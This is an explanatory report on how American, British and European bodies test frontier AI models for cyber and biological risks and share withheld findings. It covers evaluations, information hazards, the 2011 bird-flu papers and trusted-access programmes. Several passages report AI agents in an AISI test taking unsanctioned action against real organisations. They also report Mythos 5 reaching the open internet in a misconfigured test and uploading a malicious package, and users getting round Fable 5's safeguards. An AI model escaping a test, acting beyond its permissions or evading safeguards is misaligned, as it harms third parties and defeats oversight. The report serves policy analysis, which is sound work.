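# How the US, Britain and Europe share AI safety research on capabilities kept from the public

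## What is kept from the public, and who shares it

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported at the time that the model's American developer, Anthropic, had given only about 50 companies access to it. AISI had the model attack a simulated company network, and it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

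AI companies keep some models, test questions, methods and findings from the public because the companies or a government judge that other people could use them to do serious harm. Governments still need to know how large the danger is, and many of the people able to measure it work outside the company and outside its country. Since 2023, companies and governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and, to a lesser degree, the European Union have therefore developed ways to share this material with a small number of testers. They are concerned with dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities of a model that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Sharing also creates what the field calls an information hazard, the risk that true information spreads to people who could do harm with it.

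### Weights, safeguards and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without its developer. Most customers of the leading companies don't have the weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's machines, so the developer can monitor what they do and cut off their access.

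Safeguards stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. Training teaches the model to refuse them, filters check prompts and responses, and monitoring flags users who seem to be misusing the model. A developer can loosen any of these safeguards for a chosen user.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. AISI uses two common forms to test hacking. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which the model must carry out many such steps in sequence. The range in the April test has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates they would take a human 20 hours. Testers run the model several times because its results vary, and count the steps it completes each time. Mythos Preview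 completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended one.

In pre-release testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the developer makes it generally available. The timing matters because a developer who learns of a problem before release can still strengthen the safeguards, delay the launch or narrow the list of customers.

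### What a developer or tester can withhold

The most limited access a developer can share is use of a model with its safeguards on. The recipient sends requests and reads answers as any customer would, but earlier or on terms not offered to others. A recipient with bad intentions could still look for ways around the safeguards, but the developer sees the requests and can cut off access.

A model without safeguards is riskier to share, because nobody has to trick it into giving harmful help. Testers still want this version because a model that refuses a question gives little sign of whether it knows the answer, and a criminal who gets round the safeguards can use what the model knows. Developers frequently give the US government's testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. AISI tested two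 OpenAI models without their cyber safeguards for its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and cautioned that the scores do not describe the versions available to the public.

Even an honest recipient can have trouble with such a model. On 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber test, AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents, models that act on their own through software tools, had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI runs such tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters off.

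The weights are the most sensitive item. A thief who copies them can run the model privately, beyond the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot recover the stolen copy. Testers can usually work without the weights by sending requests to a copy that the developer runs, so there is seldom a good reason to send the weights abroad. Secrecy may help for only a limited time, because some developers publish their weights. AISI found that two such models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

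Releasing test questions often puts only the test itself at risk. If the questions end up in the text used to train a developer's next model, that model may recall the answers instead of working them out, which makes its score meaningless. This is one reason for a government to keep its own test questions private. In July 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, opened a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In biology and chemistry, the questions themselves can be dangerous, because a set of expert questions about the hard steps in making a weapon, with correct answers, would serve as a manual for making one.

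The methods used to bring out a capability, which testers call elicitation, are also kept from the public. They include the wording of the request, the software tools around the model, extra training, and the amount of computing the model may use on a task. AISI allowed each attempt on its April range up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. Someone with a good method can apply it to a model already on sale and get results that other customers cannot, so publishing a method can be more dangerous than publishing the score it produced.

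An attacker learns little from a score alone. The full results may include every command the model tried, which ones worked and which safeguards failed, so the record of a successful run is a worked example of an attack. But other testers need that detail to interpret the score. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second AISI range, Cooling Tower, which imitates the control systems of an industrial site. AISI could see from the record that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. A reader with only the score would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion about that skill.

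Finally, a model may find flaws in software that other people use. Until the maker fixes such a flaw and users install the fix, anyone who learns of it can attack the systems that run the software, without needing an AI model. During that time, a flaw in a common program may well be more urgent than a set of weights. But the danger fades as users update, while stolen weights stay useful for as long as somebody has the machines to run them. Testers may also find flaws by accident. Both OpenAI models got through AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, by routes that its builders had not deliberately included.

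### The parties

Nearly all the leading developers are American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI are US companies, and Google DeepMind, though its headquarters are in London, belongs to one. These developers hold their models' weights and initially decide who gets access to what. They lack the secret knowledge that governments have about weapons and hostile hackers, and an outside judgement that the public might believe.

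The US government's testing body is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By 12 October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Donald Trump began a campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI". Hendrix (2026) describes the campaign in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

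CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also brings in experts from the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Its size and standing are weaknesses. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent director in early November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials also said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

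AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also dates from November 2023, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, its own cyber ranges, and Inspect, a free software framework for evaluations used by testers in several countries, including the United States. But it has no models of its own to test and no legal power to make a company share one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, so it depends on the companies' goodwill.

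National cyber agencies know how real attackers behave and which networks matter most, and they have to warn everyone else. Britain's is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI consulted the NCSC when building the ranges that followed the April test. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately after AISI published its December 2026 results. Such an agency needs results early because repairs take time, but it has little use for the model unless it plans to search for flaws itself.

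Unlike AISI, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has legal powers. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them and appoint independent experts for the work. However, the Act's duties mostly apply to models that developers place on the European market. Models reserved for a few selected customers elsewhere may never reach that market, so the Office has the least legal power over the models that are hardest for outsiders to examine.

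Some specialist evaluators work outside government. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can finish by itself. Apollo Research, a British firm, studies whether models deceive the people who run them. Such groups bring methods and some independence, but they need access that companies are free to refuse. Universities have the most specialists in fields such as virology and cryptography, including many who could judge whether a model's worrying answer is correct. But publishing is central to their work, and they employ and teach people of many nationalities, which makes it difficult to share secret material with them.

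### Why the sharing crosses the Atlantic

The most obvious reason for sharing is that almost all the leading AI companies are in the US, as TIME noted in April 2024, while much of the testing expertise is in London. Britain started early, and by that month it had committed £100 million to its institute, against $10 million for the American one. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the US government could "lean on us a little bit" while it set up its own. The two governments signed a memorandum on joint testing that month.

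The people at risk live in many countries too. Hospitals in Leeds, Lyon and Ohio may run the same software, in which case a model that can break into one can break into the others. A government that first learns of a model's capabilities on the day of its release has no time to prepare.

None of this obliges the United States to share. American agencies could test American models alone and pass on a summary, and a government that regards these models as strategic assets has some reason to prefer that. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, but it relented after 17 days. CAISI's duties also conflict, since they include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The case for sharing depends on what a second tester adds. As long as CAISI has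 an eighth of AISI's budget, the Americans would lose expertise as well as goodwill by shutting the British out.

### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; Britain and the United States found their AI Safety Institutes a day apart.
- **1 April 2024:** The two governments sign a memorandum on joint testing.
- **1 August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
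- **November 2024:** The two institutes publish their joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; an international network of such institutes meets for the first time, in San Francisco.
- **18 December 2024:** The institutes publish their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1, which AISI lists among its reports.
- **February 2025:** The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
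- **June 2025:** The US institute becomes CAISI, by NIST's account.
- **2 August 2025:** The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview.
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **July 2026:** AISI and CAISI jointly test a Chinese model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
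- **28 July 2026:** AISI detects unsanctioned behaviour by agents in one of its cyber tests.
- **August 2026:** The White House finalises a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- **24 September 2026:** Politico reports the White House request to hold new models back from AISI.
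- **11 October 2026:** The Telegraph reports that the US government has reversed the request, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays.
- **12 October 2026:** The name CAISSI is in use in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
- **13 October 2026:** Britain and Canada renew their partnership on AI security, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).
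- **1 December 2026:** AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved its hardest cyber range.

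## Deciding what to withhold

Someone has to decide to withhold a dangerous model, method or finding from the public before anyone can choose who sees it. Most of the reasoning behind that decision predates the AI models it now applies to. Philosophers and governance researchers set it out in general terms, and biologists had to work through it quickly in late 2011, after two laboratories altered a deadly bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between mammals.

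### Harm from true information

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the standard catalogue of ways in which true information can do damage. It lists dozens, and three of them bear directly on AI models. A data hazard is a set of specific details that could be used to do harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough, since a rival then knows that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many public facts would be most useful to an attacker. An expert's warning about the worst of the countless ways to do harm saves the attacker a long search.

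A model's weights are a data hazard, and so is the full record of a successful attack. A developer that withholds all such detail and announces only that its model can break into a certain make of bank server still reveals the idea and a strong hint about where to look. Bostrom also warned that clumsy concealment can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

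Bostrom wrote that the best response is often to carry on as if there were no hazard, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. Researchers can also do less work on a dangerous subject, or publish more where partial information is the problem. But the catalogue doesn't weigh harms against benefits, and a reviewer judging a particular test result needs some way to do that.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

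Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) wrote *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* in response to a dispute over GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first held back the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news, and then released them in stages. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that hiding a weakness doesn't remove it. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy to show that the delay was futile.

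Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments often hold for software flaws, since programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Defending against published research can be harder in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters against nuclear attack.

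So the answer depends on the particular material. Shevlane and Dafoe list factors on each side, and a reviewer can take them in this order:

1. How much does the material add to what is already public?
2. Who could use it?
3. How soon will others find it for themselves?
4. Can defenders act on it?
5. Would a partial release be enough?

To judge what the material adds, the reviewer has to compare it with what an attacker could already get from libraries, search engines and commercial AI models. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes one direct measure, the uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the AI system, others attempt it without, and researchers compare the results. If both groups do equally well, there is little reason to withhold anything, except perhaps a conclusion that would draw attention to a neglected method.

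The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A state laboratory with its own experts may gain little, and a novice may not understand what to do. Within a release, a scientific insight helps experts, working code helps the less skilled, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

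AI agents probably widen this zone to include less skilled people, because the agent supplies much of the skill they lack. Agents are also cheap. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI then retried until it complied.

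Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding when to publish should weigh the chance that attackers will make the discovery themselves or hear of it from other attackers. They don't accept that another research group will soon publish the same thing as a reason to publish, because if every group reasons that way, everything gets published. Instead, they advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. That is good advice when the field can act together, but an American developer has no say over a Chinese company that publishes its model weights. The developer has to treat the likely date of that release as a limit on how long its own secrecy will be useful.

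Disclosure helps defenders only if a remedy exists and can reach everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can repair it centrally, while thousands of hospitals each have to update their own machines. Some weaknesses have no repair. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone, exploiting people's habit of trusting a voice they know. Releasing a defensive tool can also help attackers. The makers of Grover, a fake-news generator built to study the threat, found that articles that had already slipped past their detector were harder to catch, which is a reason not to give the detector to everyone.

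Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, and their examples were mostly fake text and fake voices. They saw a good case for disclosing software flaws, and a model that can hack is closer to those flaws than to fake text or voices. But a fix closes only one flaw, and the model can go on finding new ones. A developer can therefore publish each flaw once users have the fix and still withhold the model.

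That would be one of many kinds of partial release. Testers might instead publish a score, send the record of the attack only to the maker of the software, and show the method only to another government's testers. Every omission has a drawback. For example, small organisations with no security experts lose out when researchers publish only the general idea, because they need ready-made tools as much as unskilled attackers do.

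### How much time withholding gains

In July 2026, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months, which allows a rough estimate for cyber capabilities. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The upper figure comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

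Suppose a developer withholds a model because it is good at hacking, open-weight models reach the same level *L* months later, and defenders need *D* months to prepare. Withholding the model covers *L*/*D* of their preparation time, or all of it if *L* is at least as large as *D*. With a lag in AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, defenders who need 3 months finish with 1 to 4 months to spare. Defenders who need 12 months are covered for 33% to 58% of that time, then exposed for 5 to 8 months. The table adds a middle case and a 10-month lag, the longest that AISI measured in 2025.

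| Preparation needed | Covered if the lag is 4 months | Covered if it is 7 months | Covered if it is 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 33% | 58% | 83% |

The calculation assumes that defenders start work the day the closed model comes out, which is when the lag begins. If they hear about the capability two months late, the 12-month figures fall to 17% and 42%, and some defenders who need only 3 months will run out of time. If the developer tells them two months early, the figures rise to 50% and 75%. By this reckoning, a developer that keeps a model from everyone, including defenders, gains almost nothing.

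It also assumes that the lag will hold. The lag shrank between 2025 and July 2026, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Early evidence comes from Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on 16 July. NIST reported that AISI and its American counterpart found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks, though it beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 was released little more than three months after Mythos Preview, so the result fits a lag of 4 to 7 months but would also fit a longer one.

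The measurements also have limits. AISI treats the 7-month figure as the weaker one because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so a determined attacker may face a shorter lag. The calculation also covers only attackers who wait for an open model, not thieves who steal the weights or customers who get round the safeguards of a model on sale.

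The share of preparation time covered is also a poor measure of harm prevented. A third of the time could remove well over a third of the danger if defenders repair the most exposed systems first, or much less if the most dangerous systems are also the slowest to repair, as old hospital equipment may be. None of these numbers applies to biology, where AISI's study took no measurements and a remedy might take years.

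### What rivals can tell each other

Defenders can start early only if somebody tells them about a capability, and the company that knows about it may not want to help its competitors. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers would want to share research widely for their own sakes. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information. One example is research on risk thresholds, the levels of measured danger at which a developer must act. Contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, the EU AI Office and Tsinghua University in Beijing, all in a personal capacity.

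Song and colleagues suggest that a company or country which finds that a new system could help criminals worldwide may want to warn the others, so that they can reduce the risk. But they say that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, rather than just testing for them, could be sensitive to share.

That distinction is hard to apply because a tester who wants to show that a model can't do something has to try hard to make it do it, so a good test is often also a good method of elicitation. A rival who receives the warning without the method must trust it or rediscover the method. The warning is also an idea hazard, because it reveals that the capability is within reach. The argument from mutual interest is strong for capabilities that would help criminals, whom no government wants to arm, but much weaker for hacking skills that a government may want for its own spies.

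### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists had already tried to publish a warning without the method. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his group had made a form that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had done comparable work. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

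US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) what to do. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011, all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals leave out key details and that only researchers with a need to know receive them (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The journals agreed, *Science* on condition that the US government write a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. In January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

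The sharing plan failed. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that no good international mechanism existed for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Many of the people with the best reason to see the details were outside the United States. Fouchier wanted countries with H5N1 outbreaks to know the mutations so that they could act aggressively if the same mutations appeared in the wild, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. He also thought that terrorists had much easier options than his virus. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva ended with a call for full publication.

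The board met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed its advice. It backed Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, with some changes. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The researchers had supplied more data and clarifications, and the altered viruses no longer appeared both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and other countries might stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding them. The six dissenters believed Fouchier's paper would make misuse possible immediately. They also doubted surveillance was good enough to catch such a strain before it spread.

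CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reported that one dissenter, Michael Osterholm, charged in a leaked letter that US officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to bring about the reversal. Berns's account gives some context for that charge but doesn't prove it. The government had no other way to share the details, which gave it a strong reason to want full publication. Both camps agreed that there was a critical need for a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate use for them.

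The Dutch government considered an export licence the only instrument available, according to van der Bruggen (2015) in *Gain-of-Function Debate*. EU law requires a licence to export information that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and Dutch officials applied this rule to Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript. Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, and a ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and the two papers appeared in May and June.

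Erasmus went to court over the principle and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because Erasmus had received its licence and so had no case to bring, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The Dutch government took this as support for its approach. Van der Bruggen thought the law was still unclear, which seems the fairer reading, since the appeal court never decided whether the rule applied to publications.

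The affair suggests that a body recommending partial release should first make sure that someone can deliver the withheld part. It also suggests reviewing research earlier, because, as Holtcamp notes, it is virtually impossible to control a manuscript's spread once it exists. In March 2012 the White House issued a policy that moved the review to the proposal stage, and Epstein finds that it would have caught the H5N1 work. But that policy and its successors, up to the 2024 version, apply only to government-funded research. The same approach would miss most frontier AI development, which private companies fund themselves.

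### A written procedure

The advice on the bird-flu papers came with no date for review, and no outsider had a formal right to challenge it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Navaie proposes a procedure for AI safety research that includes both a review date and a formal right for outsiders to challenge, but says it still needs trials.

The procedure starts with a disclosure ladder of four levels. At level 0, researchers publish their code, results, test procedure and as much of the data as the law allows. At level 1, they publish with the dangerous prompts, weights or attack details removed, and record the reason for removing them. At level 2, they give the sensitive parts to vetted outsiders who can repeat the work or try to break it. At level 3, they announce that the material exists and why they are holding it, and release it when the risk has fallen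 or a remedy is ready. Navaie's model is the drug industry, which keeps its manufacturing methods secret but publishes trial protocols and side effects.

A committee decides on each restriction. It has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study, and an external expert in the subject. Where the knowledge is proprietary, a company may replace the external expert with its own safety team, but a named outsider must still take part if the researchers claim their work reduces a catastrophic risk. For claims used to justify releasing a model or making policy, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments.

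The committee members sign a five-part form stating who could misuse the material and by what means, how likely and how bad the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level of the ladder applies, and when or under what condition they will review the decision. A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then records the level, the kinds of material withheld, the basic reason, the review date and the members' names. Anyone may object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee is not independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A fresh committee, with at least half its members new to the case, then decides.

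A committee could use AISI's figures to choose the review date. If it withheld a cyber finding in July 2026 because only closed models could exploit it, it should have reviewed that decision by November, when open models might have caught up. For a biology finding, the committee would need another basis for the date.

Unlike the members of NSABB, the bird-flu board, the committee's members would not necessarily hold security clearances. Holtcamp describes an earlier paper on a mousepox virus that killed normally resistant mice. Someone might have applied the paper's method to smallpox, but neither the researchers nor the journal's editors could see the classified information about who might hold smallpox. A committee of university and company researchers could misjudge an AI finding in the same way, and Navaie's minimum membership does not include anyone from a government. The public log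 also carries some risk, because attackers can learn from it that something valuable exists, roughly what it is and who knows about it.

### Objections to secrecy

Scientists trust a result more once other people have repeated it, and they can't repeat what they can't see. Vetted outsiders could repeat withheld work, as at level 2 of Navaie's ladder. Publication alone doesn't ensure an independent check either. In a pilot study of ten publicly available AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share could be as high as about 28%, and only one person coded the papers. Even so, one replicator with a contract and full access may be more useful than many readers who never try to repeat the work. That depends on who picks the replicator, because a developer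 will be tempted to choose a friendly one.

Secrecy also lets mistakes go uncorrected. The board first voted on bird-flu manuscripts that their authors later clarified, and much of the board changed its mind after seeing more data and hearing from critics abroad. The case shows how much a judgement of danger can change once more people examine it. It doesn't prove that secrecy would have preserved an error, because the six dissenters never accepted that the first vote was wrong. Navaie's right to contest helps with mistakes about the restriction, since an outsider can point to an overdue review or a compromised committee. It helps less with mistakes in the withheld work, which the outsider can't read.

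The suspicion that people withhold research out of self-interest is the hardest to answer. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to secrets tend to see publication as a threat because much of their power comes from that access. AI companies have a more obvious interest, since calling a method too dangerous to publish keeps it from competitors and is also good advertising. Shevlane and Dafoe add that open research lets outsiders see what goes on inside the companies. Bostrom thought that perhaps the best argument for strict openness was itself an information hazard: scholars who allow themselves convenient exceptions may lose the habit of reporting truthfully.

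Navaie replies, correctly, that a signed form and a public log make a false claim of danger riskier for whoever makes it. But the same ladder also protects trade secrets, so a reader who sees a level 2 entry may not be able to tell whether the company is protecting the public or its profits. The committee should have to log the two reasons separately.

Outsiders can learn more about a company's reasons for secrecy from how it treats a competent tester who promises confidentiality. A developer that fears only misuse risks little by letting a government institute check its claim of danger. A developer that refuses may sincerely worry about leaks, but it is asking the public to accept its word about the danger of something it also profits from keeping secret.

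## Choosing who may use a withheld model

A developer can keep a model from the public and still let selected people use it, a practice the industry calls trusted access. The developer checks who the applicants are, then gives them a model that others can't have, or a version of a public model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both built such programmes in 2026, mainly for computer security, where attackers and defenders often make the same requests. As OpenAI explained in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), someone who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to repair a program or break into it. A filter can't distinguish the two from the request alone, so OpenAI decided to check who the user is as well.

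### How a developer restricts access

OpenAI's programme is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak. Under the rules that OpenAI published after releasing GPT-6.2, individuals, companies and governments can all apply. Individuals must be at least 18 and verify their identity. An administrator has to submit a company's application, and OpenAI may ask about the company's security skills and the work it has in mind. Buying other OpenAI products doesn't guarantee approval. In April 2026 government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). (The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence.)

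Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test. They may not resell the access or build it into a product for their customers. The usual safeguards apply until an administrator turns on the reduced ones for particular staff or projects. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, accepts requests only from approved network addresses. These rules limit what a thief could do with a vetted user's password. For similar reasons, OpenAI told individual users in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) to adopt physical security keys from 1 September 2026.

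Developers also monitor users after approving them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company stores customers' requests to its restricted Mythos models, and the answers, for 30 days by default. When a filter flags a conversation, OpenAI may review others from the same account. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* gives roughly the reason that one request for attack code can be ordinary research, while a long series may show a criminal at work.

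If a user turns out to be dangerous, the developer can end their access by closing the account, because the user never had the weights. But it can't take back attack code or details of software flaws that the user has already obtained. Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving by itself. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a misconfigured test and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

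### What OpenAI's vetted users receive

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the levels of access differed in May. When a user asks for working attack code for a publicly known flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. A vetted user gets the code and a practice server to run it on. If that user then asks for an attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool and tries it on a test server. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to a smaller group who protect critical infrastructure.

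In August OpenAI introduced two tiers of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which remove different safeguards. Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the refusals the model had learned in training. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI then tested both models on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% for Blue users, so removing the filters made almost no difference to the riskiest requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test mostly measured how often the models refused, rather than how skilled they were. In another OpenAI test, which involved finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol.

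OpenAI required more vetting as its models improved. By the time of GPT-6.2, Blue approval alone reduced refusals only on earlier or smaller models. Users needed Red approval, which is generally closed to individuals, to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber required both Red and another approval.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

At first, Anthropic itself chose which organisations could use a model that was unavailable to the public in any form. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, some of them decades old. It still published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it wasn't selling generally, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

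Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. It had not yet developed them, and didn't know of any other developer that had. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without good safeguards, and wanted the people who maintain the most important software to get a head start.

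Some experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*. Others pointed to OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2. In AISI's test, Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a whole simulated company network. This is good independent evidence that the advance was real, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic could have released the model safely with safeguards.

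On 9 June, a week after saying that good enough safeguards didn't exist, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for the general public. Fable 5 blocked some high-risk requests and passed them to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Within days, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, the US government restricted Fable 5 and the new Mythos 5 under export law, citing reports that users could get round Fable's safeguards.

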